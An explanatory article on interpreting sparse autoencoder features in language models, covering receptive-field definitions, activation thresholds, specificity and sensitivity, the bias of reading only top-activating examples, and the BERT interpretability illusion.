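# Receptive fields of sparse autoencoder features: reading a feature's meaning from the text that activates it

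## Sparse autoencoder features and what a receptive field is

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can name. These parts are called features, or latents in many papers. A large SAE has millions of features, each of which fires on only some pieces of text. Those pieces of text make up the feature's receptive field, a term that comes from the study of vision.

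Training does not label a feature, so to find out what it means, a researcher usually reads some of the text in its receptive field and writes a short explanation, such as "Arabic script" or "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge". That explanation may be right, too broad, too narrow, or true only of the passages the researcher read. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions of the feature, its receptive field, and what it means for an explanation to fit.

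### Why researchers do not simply read neurons

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activity vector. This vector depends on the token and the ones before it, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

In some parts of the model, each number in the vector is the output of one neuron. The simplest way to study the model would be to look at what text makes each neuron fire, but a single neuron often fires on unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

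One likely cause is superposition. There are far more things worth representing in text than there are neurons, but only a few of them are present at any one token. A model can therefore give each thing its own combination of neurons and use the same neurons in many combinations. Superposition may not be the only cause, though. Bricken and colleagues calculate a small example in which a neuron mixes unrelated things without it. The model in the example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and the text comes in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own distinctive token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

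- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly on A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is ¾ · ln 3, or about 0.8.
- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.7.

The second arrangement has the lower loss, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE looks for directions in the space of activity vectors, where a direction can be any combination of neurons. It has two layers. The first, the encoder, turns an activity vector x into one number for each feature, the feature's activation:

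fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ a constant, both of which the SAE learns for feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an activation is either zero (the feature is silent) or positive (it fires, more or less strongly). The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activity vector from the activations:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

Each dᵢ is the direction that belongs to feature i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

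L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most activations to zero, and λ sets its strength. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the loss. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise the SAE could cut the penalty in half without changing the rebuilt vector, by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction.

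The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It has no term for meaning, but researchers hope that a feature which helps with sparse reconstruction will also be one a person can recognise.

The dictionary, meaning the full set of features, is usually much larger than the activity vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activity vectors from a 512-neuron layer in a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on average at any one token. Roughly 65% of the 34 million were dead, meaning they did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

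The L1 penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including large ones that should stay large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 without the penalty and used a TopK encoder instead. TopK computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero, so the loss needs only its first term. The researcher chooses the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ to get roughly the right number. Weak activations mostly disappear, and Gao and colleagues found that a random sample of the text on which a feature fires then tends to be more uniform in meaning. But every token gets exactly k features, however simple or complicated the text is at that point, and they think this is probably not ideal.

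The choice of encoder also affects what a receptive field is. With ReLU, whether a feature fires depends only on the activity vector and the feature's own weights. A flat boundary divides the space of vectors in two, and the feature fires on one side of it. With TopK, whether a feature fires also depends on the rest of the dictionary, so a feature can be inactive on a passage that matches it well because k other features scored higher there. A third encoder, JumpReLU, treats each feature separately, as ReLU does, but sets any value below a positive threshold to zero.

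### From the visual cortex to language models

In 1906 the physiologist Charles Sherrington used the term "receptive field" for the area of a dog's skin where a stimulus could set off the scratch reflex. Keffer Hartline applied it to single neurons in the frog's retina in 1938. Most people now associate the term with work that began with Hubel and Wiesel's *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). The cells they called simple cells each respond to light in one small, elongated region of the visual field, and a bar of light must lie at a particular angle to excite them. Describing such a cell's receptive field means specifying both where the stimulus must be and what it must look like.

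Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, offered a statistical explanation for why cells have fields like these. They had an algorithm learn a set of elements from which it could rebuild small patches of natural images, using only a few elements for each patch. Although the algorithm had no information about cells, the elements it learned were localized, oriented and selective for detail at a certain scale, the same properties physiologists had measured in simple cells. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, studied the case SAEs normally use, in which the code has more elements than the input has dimensions.

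An SAE does to activity vectors what that algorithm did to image patches, and researchers have adopted the vocabulary along with the method. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, plot "receptive fields" of SAE features for the days of the week. They also plot "tuning curves", which in neuroscience show how strongly a cell responds as a stimulus varies. When they tested years in order, some features fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others varied with the decade.

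The analogy is loose in one respect. A physiologist can draw a simple cell's field as a patch on a screen. The field of an SAE feature is a collection of passages with no natural layout, and the path from the passage to the feature runs through many layers of a language model. The boundary that a feature draws among activity vectors may be flat, but the corresponding boundary among texts can be as irregular as the model's own processing makes it. (Engineers who build image-recognition networks also use "receptive field" for the region of the input that can affect a unit at all. For a language model that would be every token up to the current one, which is of little use here.)

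### The definition, and what a threshold does to it

Write x(t, p) for the activity vector at position p in text t. The receptive field of feature i is the set of pairs

Rᵢ = { (t, p) : fᵢ(x(t, p)) > 0 }

The members of a receptive field are pairs because a token alone does not determine whether the feature fires. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut passages to ten tokens on either side of the token where a feature had fired, and many features no longer fired on their own examples. The token at position p is the firing token, though an earlier word may trigger the activation.

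Nobody sees the whole set, since it covers every text that anyone could write. Researchers instead run a sample of text through the model and record where each feature fires, so the results depend on the sample. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, to study an SAE with 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B. About 15% of the features never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%. A feature that looks dead may respond only to a kind of text that the sample lacks.

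The definition puts the cut at zero, which counts the faintest activation as a member. One can put it higher:

Rᵢ(θ) = { (t, p) : fᵢ(x(t, p)) > θ }

Raising the threshold θ can only remove members from the set, and those that remain are often more uniform. Of all the tokens that activate Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, 81% are Arabic. The share is 25% among tokens that barely activate it and 98% among those with an activation above 5. Similarly, nearly all the strongest activations of Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature are on references to the bridge, while the weaker ones include references to similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions.

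Weak activations may be noise from an imperfect SAE, in which case a higher threshold removes the noise. Templeton and colleagues report that setting small activations to zero can make a feature match its explanation better without making the rebuilt vectors much worse. But weak activations may also carry information, for instance about how confident the model is or how typical the example is, and a higher threshold would then remove part of what the feature represents. In either case, a description that fits Rᵢ(θ) for a high θ need not fit Rᵢ, so the top-activating examples, the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, can be misleading.

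### Tokens, contexts, and tokens in contexts

Receptive fields differ in how much of the text around the firing token matters. Bricken and colleagues found examples all along the range.

Some features fire on a single token. One fires on " P", a space and a capital P, when it begins a longer word such as "Pattern", and it seems to fire on every instance. Such features puzzled Bricken and colleagues at first, because the model could get the same effect from simple statistics about which token follows which. They appeared mostly in small dictionaries. In larger ones, a family of narrower features replaced the " P" feature, each firing on " P" in a different context.

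Other features respond to a token in a certain context. One fires on "the" in mathematical prose and makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. It fires most strongly on "the", but also fires on "special" and "this" when a noun phrase is about to follow, so the category is not exact. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to "the", each in a different setting.

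Some features respond to the kind of text a token appears in, whatever the token is. The smallest dictionary has one for base64, an encoding that turns arbitrary data into long strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. It seems to fire on every token of such a string.

Two edits to a passage can distinguish single-token features, context features, and features for a token in a context. If we replace the text around the firing token, a single-token feature still fires. If we instead replace the token with another that could plausibly appear there, a context feature still fires. A feature for a token in a context usually stops firing after either edit. Someone who sees twenty passages with "the" highlighted, and doesn't notice that all twenty are about mathematics, will explain the feature as "the word 'the'". That explanation fits every passage but is badly wrong because it leaves out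 the mathematical context.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Checking only whether the passages fit the explanation does not detect the mistake just described. One also has to check whether the feature fires on other text that fits. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations that fit the explanation, and sensitivity is the share of text fitting the explanation that activates the feature.

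Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens out of a million, and 900 of those 1,000 fit the explanation. In the whole million, 3,000 tokens fit it.

| | Fits the explanation | Does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Feature silent | 2,100 | 996,900 | 999,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Sensitivity is 900 out of 3,000, or 30%. A researcher who read only the text on which the feature fires would find that nine in ten tokens fit the explanation, but would not see the 2,100 other fitting tokens on which it doesn't fire. Accuracy doesn't help here, because the explanation correctly predicts whether the feature fires on 99.8% of tokens, while always predicting that it doesn't fire is correct on 99.9%.

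Each measure is easy to satisfy alone. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a toy example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the first three. The explanation "animal" has 100% specificity, since everything that fires the neuron is an animal, but only 50% sensitivity. "Dog" has 100% sensitivity but 67% specificity. Only "pet" scores 100% on both. Broadening an explanation can never lower its specificity, and the explanation "text" would have 100% specificity for every feature in every SAE.

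Low sensitivity can mean that the explanation is too broad for a feature that quite reliably detects something narrower, or that the explanation is right but the feature fires inconsistently. Tian and colleagues try to avoid this ambiguity by leaving out the explanation. They give a language model passages on which a feature fires, have it write similar ones, and count how often the feature fires on those. To the extent that the new passages are similar, this sensitivity depends only on the feature.

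The literature uses these words inconsistently because papers differ on what they treat as the classifier. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector of a concept. Gao and colleagues, Oikarinen and colleagues, and Paulo and colleagues instead treat the explanation as the classifier, which predicts when the feature fires. The explanation's recall is then the share of the feature's activations that it covers, which is the feature's specificity. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", with the explanation "stop". They say this explanation has good recall and poor precision, which means high specificity and low sensitivity for the feature in the terms defined above.

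| Who | Their term | What it measures | In the terms above | Value in the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | specificity | share of activations where the concept is present | specificity | 90% |
| Bricken and colleagues; Templeton and colleagues | sensitivity | share of text with the concept on which the feature fires | sensitivity | 30% |
| Gao and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues; Paulo and colleagues | recall | share of activations that the explanation covers | specificity | 90% |
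| Gao and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues; Paulo and colleagues | precision | share of text fitting the explanation on which the feature fires | sensitivity | 30% |
| Paulo and colleagues | sensitivity | accuracy of the explanation on text where the feature fires | specificity | 90% |
| Paulo and colleagues | specificity | accuracy of the explanation on text where the feature is silent | neither | 99.8% |
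| Tian and colleagues | sensitivity | share of newly written, similar text on which the feature fires | sensitivity, with no explanation involved | needs new text |

The percentages also depend on the mix of text. Paulo and colleagues score an explanation on 100 passages where the feature fires and 100 where it does not. With the proportions in the count above, the explanation would match 90 of the passages where the feature fires and, on average, about 0.2 of the others. Its precision on this sample would be 99.8%, even though the feature misses 70% of the text it is supposed to respond to.

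## Reading the passages on which a feature fires

Before anyone can measure how well an explanation fits, someone has to write one, usually after reading passages on which the feature fires.

### From a text collection to a name

The ordinary procedure has five steps:

1. Run a large collection of text through the language model, and put the activity vector at every token through the SAE.
2. For each feature, store the tokens on which it fired, the activation at each one, and some of the surrounding text.
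3. Sort these passages by activation, strongest first.
4. Read the first ten or twenty, with each token shaded according to the activation there.
5. Write a short explanation of what the passages have in common.

Templeton and colleagues show passages from the top 20 for each feature they discuss, with shading that runs from no colour where the feature is inactive to orange where it fires most strongly. The shading shows which words activate the feature. Without it, a passage about a bridge, a park and a sunset could be an example of any of the three. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is easy to name because all five passages they print for it name the bridge, though one is about a park next to it and in another the writer wants to get there before sunset.

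Other features are harder to interpret, such as feature 2895 of an SAE that Joseph Bloom released for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Its page on Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up features, covers 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens of web text. The page gives the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.022%, which would be about 690 tokens in that much text. It also lists tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, including "keepers", "plane", "cloth" and "field".

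The page has two explanations, both written by language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "references to a specific location on a sports field", while GPT-4o mini wrote that the feature responds to the concept of "field" in various contexts. Only the second explanation covers a farmer's field or a magnetic field, but it doesn't cover a sentence about the penalty area that never uses the word "field", as the first does. According to its documentation, Neuronpedia gets such explanations by showing a GPT model the feature's top activations. Users can vote on explanations, add their own, or test one by typing in text and seeing whether the feature fires.

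### Why the strongest passages are a biased sample

Someone who reads the top 20 of 690 activations has read the strongest 3%, not a random sample. Suppose a feature has two meanings, and the second makes up 10% of its receptive field. Twenty random activations would contain no examples of the second meaning with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the second meaning never makes the feature fire strongly, the top 20 never include it.

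Reading more random activations steadily reduces the risk of missing the second meaning, which falls below 5% with 29 activations. For a rarer meaning that makes up 1% of the field, reaching that level takes 299 activations. Reading further down the sorted list may not reduce the risk at all for a long time. If the second meaning occurs only in the weaker half of the 690 activations, none of the first 345 passages will show it.

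A larger text collection makes the top examples less representative. With ten times as much text, the same feature would fire on about 6,900 tokens, and the top 20 would be the strongest 0.3% of these. A random sample of 20 would be as representative as before.

The forum post *Activation Pattern SVD* says that top examples may be anomalies, and that conclusions drawn from a few of them may not hold for most examples. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two clear cases. One feature fires most strongly on text about nuclear weapons, such as a passage on building atomic bombs, and more weakly on text about international conflict in general, including a passage about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature fires most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle. Its weaker activations are on a mixture of spacecraft and other things, including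 the word "enterprise" in a reference to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise, which shares its name with a Space Shuttle.

A random sample can miss a feature's strong activations. If only 10% of the activations are strong, a random sample of twenty has a 12% chance of including none of them, and the reader may see only noise. One solution is to divide the activation range into bands and read some passages from each.

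### A blinded rating across the activation range

Bricken and colleagues sampled text from across each feature's activation range because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on the strongest activations. They write that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at weaker activations. They divided each feature's range, from zero to the maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and took examples from each. Co-author Adam Jermyn then scored features and neurons without knowing which were which.

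For each feature or neuron, Jermyn first formed an explanation from the passages in all the intervals and from the tokens that became more likely when it fired. The score was the sum of five ratings:

| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the explanation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly firing tokens in the passages fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens made more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those did not fit, whether their effects differed clearly in size from the rest | 0–1 |
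| How specific the explanation is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, because the one-point item applies only when the rating above it is less than perfect.

Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median feature interval scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which means that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. Bricken and colleagues say that, "very subjectively", features scoring above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

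The gap between 12 and 0 is too large to blame on the details of the rubric, but only five of the 14 points depend on whether the tokens in the interval fit the explanation. The other nine concern the explanation itself and the feature's effect on the next token, so an interval in which nothing fitted could score 9. A score of 12 guarantees at least 3 of the 5 points for fit. At least half of the feature intervals therefore fitted their explanations moderately well, in the judgement of one rater who was also an author.

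Passages from intervals with stronger activations fitted the explanation better than those from intervals with weaker ones. This difference matters more than the median suggests, because the intervals have equal width and can hold very different numbers of activations. If 80% of a feature's activations fall in the lowest interval, a reader who takes two passages from each of the 11 intervals will draw only 9% of the sample from that interval (2 of 22), while a random sample of 22 would include about 18 passages from it. Sampling by interval can therefore show whether the meaning changes along the range, but it gives a poor estimate of how often the explanation is right.

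### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues looked at the whole range for a few features in Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose ones with straightforward explanations and did not present them as typical. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they took roughly 1,000 activations from the text used to train the SAE and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each one matched the explanation:

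- 0: the explanation is irrelevant to the whole passage.
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to something far from the highlighted text.
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to something close by.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text.

They also checked a number of the examples by hand. Claude 3 Opus graded the strongest activations as highly consistent with the explanation and gave lower grades to weaker ones. The other features behaved similarly. One, called "transit infrastructure", fires strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. It fires weakly on text such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

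These grades concern only text on which the feature fires, so they measure specificity. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity much harder to measure because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a concept. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly on every sentence and had the highest average activation of any feature.

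This check rules out reading the feature as a detector for the English words "Golden Gate", which appear in all five printed top examples. The feature evidently responds to the bridge under other names as well. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is about as central an example as one could find, so a handful of them cannot show how often the feature fires on passing mentions.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, objects to the feature's name. It estimates by eye, from the graph of the grades in Anthropic's paper, that the median activation is "irrelevant" to the bridge by that paper's own rubric and that the name fits less than 10% of the activations. The critique compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes a real association in extreme cases but leaves out most of what water does.

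Both descriptions of the feature can be right. The name fits Rᵢ(θ) when the threshold θ is high, but if the critique's interpretation of the graph is roughly correct, it fits Rᵢ as a whole poorly. Readers of the paper can easily miss this difference because the feature pages show examples from evenly spaced intervals but not the share of activations in each. The critique recommends that Anthropic add that share. It also suggests searching a text collection for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting how strongly the feature fires on each instance, to test its sensitivity to ordinary mentions.

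The choice of threshold matters in practice. Suppose a company wants to shut down an AI system whenever a "code error" feature fires. According to the critique, such a feature also fires on many things that are not code errors, so the company would keep shutting the system down when there was no error. A higher threshold would prevent most of these false alarms, but some real errors would then go undetected.

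### Why weak activations fit less well

Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the drop in specificity, and they do not choose between them.

The size of a feature's activation may represent the model's confidence that something is present. A weak activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature on "Golden" would then mean that the bridge is one of several possible continuations. If so, the feature's explanation is right, and weak activations should occur mainly where the text is ambiguous.

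A feature may fire most strongly on central examples of a concept and more weakly on things that resemble them. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, seems to fire weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives a simpler example, with counts of the tokens in each part of a feature's activation range. Most were apostrophes, especially at high activations, and many of the tokens with weaker activations were other punctuation marks. We would not expect this pattern if the weak activations were random noise.

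**Interference.** A model that represents more things than it has dimensions cannot make all their directions perpendicular. Suppose the direction for the bridge has length 1 and its dot product with the direction for an unrelated topic is 0.1. When that topic is present at strength 10, it adds 1 to the bridge feature's value, and the feature may fire weakly. The overlap is in the language model itself, so it would affect even an SAE that found exactly the right direction. SAEs seem to compensate to some extent. Bricken and colleagues found that when features have similar decoder directions, their encoder weights differ more, which helps keep one feature from firing on another's examples.

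**A slightly wrong direction.** The SAE may also have learned a direction that is a little off. Let u be the direction that the model uses for a concept and v a perpendicular direction for something else, both of length 1. If the encoder's direction w also has length 1 and leans from u towards v by an angle φ, then

w · (a·u + b·v) = a·cos φ + b·sin φ

where a and b are the strengths of the two things. With an angle of 20 degrees, the concept at strength 10 contributes 9.4, and the other thing at strength 10 contributes 3.4. The top examples would all show the concept, and the other thing would turn up only lower down. Bricken and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the inconsistency in their weaker intervals. A better SAE would remove the problem.

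**A wrong explanation.** Finally, the feature may be coherent and the explanation slightly wrong. The transit feature is a good candidate, because "ways of getting through or across something" would cover the through-holes that seemed to be an exception, as well as tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Similarly, the feature that fires strongly on nuclear weapons might represent armed conflict, with nuclear weapons as its most extreme form.

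Reading the passages is rarely enough to tell which of these explanations is right. The USS Enterprise example fits at least three of them. The activation may reflect the model's uncertainty about which Enterprise the text refers to, a relation the model represents between ships and spacecraft, or a partial response to the name. To test for interference, one could check whether weak activations tend to coincide with strong activations of some unrelated feature. To test whether the explanation of the feature is wrong, one could write a broader one and check whether it fits both the weakly and the strongly activating passages without also fitting much text on which the feature doesn't fire.

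The accounts can also all be true, for different features or for different parts of one feature's activation range. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, but they often find that lower activations keep some connection to the explanation. The apostrophe counts and the through-holes support that finding, which is a reason not to dismiss all lower activations as noise.

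### Do the strong activations matter most?

Both Anthropic papers reply that strong activations are the most important to get right because they have the largest effect on the model. This argument is good for the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied. A feature's activation multiplies a fixed set of numbers, which the model adds to its scores for possible next tokens. Apart from a rescaling step, doubling the activation doubles the effect. In a larger model, later layers process the result before it reaches the output. Bricken and colleagues think larger activations usually have larger effects there too, but say they have no watertight argument.

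If effects are proportional to activations, a fair measure of specificity should count each activation by its size:

weighted specificity = (sum of activations on tokens that fit) / (sum of all activations)

Bricken and colleagues plot this kind of distribution for their Arabic script feature and call it an "expected value plot". Most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. A commenter on the critique of the Golden Gate Bridge feature proposes the same measure for that feature.

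How much the weighting helps depends on how weak the weak activations are. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens. It fires strongly on 100 of them, with an average activation of 8, and weakly on the other 900. Only the 100 fit the explanation, so the feature's ordinary specificity is 10%.

| Average weak activation | Total from strong activations | Total from weak activations | Weighted specificity |
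|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 2 | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |

So if the name fits less than a tenth of the activations, as the critique claims, it could still account for most of the feature's total activation, or for less than a third. The reply therefore requires a calculation for each feature, and the result for Arabic script can't be assumed to hold for the others.

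Weighting by size is also the wrong measure for some purposes. An alarm that goes off whenever a feature fires treats weak and strong activations alike. The same commenter notes that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. A later part of the model might combine a weak Golden Gate Bridge activation with a weak activation for positive sentiment, and someone who understands only the strong activations of the first feature could not explain the result.

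If most activations are weak, it is also harder to explain what the model is doing at a particular token. Most of the features active at a typical token would be weakly active, and their names, taken from top examples, may not apply. The critique suggests hiding every feature below about half of its maximum. It is unclear whether this would leave enough to read, and the critique asks Anthropic to measure how many tokens have any feature above that level.

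### What researchers sample now

Much everyday work still relies on top examples. One of Neuronpedia's explanation methods, *np_max-act-logits*, shows a language model 24 tokens around a feature's strongest activations, the token where each peak occurs, and the ten next tokens that the feature promotes most. A simpler version, *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens. A language model can only describe the passages it is given, so the choice of sample matters just as much in automated pipelines such as the one by Paulo and colleagues.

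Some researchers start from a text and look for features that fire on it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that make Alibaba's Qwen3 models refuse requests. They wrote an example in which a user asks how to hack into a computer system and the assistant declines, then measured how often and how strongly each feature fired on the tokens of the refusal. This method finds candidates quickly, but it doesn't show what else those features fire on. They then tested the candidates by steering the model.

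Another option is to use only passages with activations above a fixed threshold. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) did this to compare several kinds of SAE by their number of interpretable features, dropping features with fewer than four such passages. A higher threshold gives fewer features of better quality. At a threshold of 15, the paper counted over 1,000 features for a ReLU SAE, over 3,000 for a TopK SAE, over 4,000 for its own design, and about 200 for a crosscoder, a related method that combines several layers. But an activation of 15 may be near the maximum for one method and in the middle of the range for another, and the paper acknowledges that the shared threshold may be unfair to the crosscoder.

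Other recent work tests features across their whole activation range. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. A judge sees four examples on which a feature fires and one intruder, and must pick out the intruder. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers ran six trials for each tenth of the activation range that had examples, and called a feature interpretable if the judge was right in at least half of all its trials. A feature can therefore pass without being interpretable throughout the range. If the judge always succeeded on the stronger half of the range and could only guess on the weaker half, its average success rate would be 60%.

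*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the two approaches. One language model writes an explanation of each feature from up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the activations above zero. Each quartile holds a quarter of the activations, however wide its range, so weak activations cannot all fall into one interval. Up to half of the 30 examples still come from the strongest quarter, because the top ten belong there too. A second language model then uses the explanation to predict whether the feature fires on up to 50 other examples from across the quartiles and 50 random ones on which it does not fire. These come from a separate set of articles, so an explanation that fits only the passages used to write it should do badly.

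## Comparisons with other text, random directions and random networks

Twenty top examples about the same subject are strong evidence that a feature represents that subject only if top examples rarely look this coherent when there is no concept to find. Researchers have tested this by repeating the reading with other text collections, with directions chosen at random, and with networks whose weights are random numbers. Most of these controls also produced coherent examples, so coherence alone is weak evidence of a concept.

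### One neuron and four text collections

The best-known case predates SAEs and concerns BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT places a special marker at the start of each sentence, and its final vector at that marker can summarize the whole sentence. Each of the vector's 768 numbers counts here as a neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model. They then picked neurons at random and, for each one, read the ten sentences in each collection that activated it most.

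In 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 ask what a song means, for example Eric Clapton's "Angel". In 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, they describe events on a particular date, such as Everton football club's stadium talks in June 2006. In 198,085 sentences from online novels, they describe characters taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. (The fourth collection was a more general sample of 203,736 Wikipedia sentences.) Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt the explanation they drew from it.

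To see how common this is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

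| Ten sentences | Number judged | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Patterns were nearly six times as common in a neuron's top ten sentences as in random sentences, so a neuron's ranking of sentences isn't arbitrary. But patterns were about as common for random directions, and about as strong, covering an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. Finding a pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a more natural unit than any other direction. The samples are small, so the comparison could have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points either way.

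Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four collections. The pattern in any one collection is real, but we cannot infer from it what the neuron responds to in general. This is the "interpretability illusion" of the title.

### Why almost any direction looks meaningful

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each collection fills its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy. The Quora questions furthest along a direction are therefore in a different region from the sentences in novels furthest along it, and there is no reason for the two groups to resemble each other.

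Pooling the collections would only hide this problem. When the researchers compared the top-ten activations from pairs of collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, all ten sentences from one collection had higher activations than all ten from the other, so a pooled top ten would come entirely from one collection. Reading the top examples from each collection separately is better.

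The second cause explains why there are patterns at all. BERT gives similar vectors to sentences about similar things. If x and y are the vectors of two sentences and p is any direction of length 1, then

|p · x − p · y| ≤ ‖x − y‖

so sentences that are close together have similar activations along every direction. Whichever sentence comes first, its near neighbours will not be far behind, and several of them may reach the top ten. A reader then sees a group of sentences on one subject, even though the direction has no special connection with that subject.

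To test this, the researchers measured each top sentence's similarity to its nearest neighbours in the full space and to the other top sentences. They then scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0004). This supports the proposed cause, but both overlaps are small, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion that cause explains.

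The third cause is the annotators' readiness to see patterns. The six annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per direction. In more than half of the random sets, at least one annotator found a pattern.

A few unusual sentences are also top examples for many neurons. A Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, full of nested quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest made up 48% of all top examples. These sentences give many neurons the same apparent meaning, but they are not the main cause of the illusion, which persisted when the researchers removed them.

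Some directions kept the same meaning across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, this happened for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neuron and word, against 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than the chance rate of less than one in ten million.

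### How far this applies to SAE features

The BERT experiment's results for random directions are less damaging to SAEs than they may seem, because the experiment did not test the kind of directions an SAE learns. If a model uses superposition, its neurons are not expected to be special directions, and an SAE is meant to find the directions that are.

Unlike BERT neurons, SAE features are also inactive on most text. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so every collection has a top ten, even if nothing in it matches what the neuron represents. An SAE feature may not fire on a collection at all. The counts by Paulo and colleagues for Gemma 2 9B show how much this depends on the text. They used RedPajama as a sample of web text and the Pile as a collection closer to the SAE's training data.

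| Features in the SAE | Text | Length of each stretch, in tokens | Fire at most 200 times | Never fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 256 | 30% | 15% |
| 131,000 | RedPajama | 1,024 | – | 5% |
| 131,000 | The Pile | 256 | 15% | 1% |
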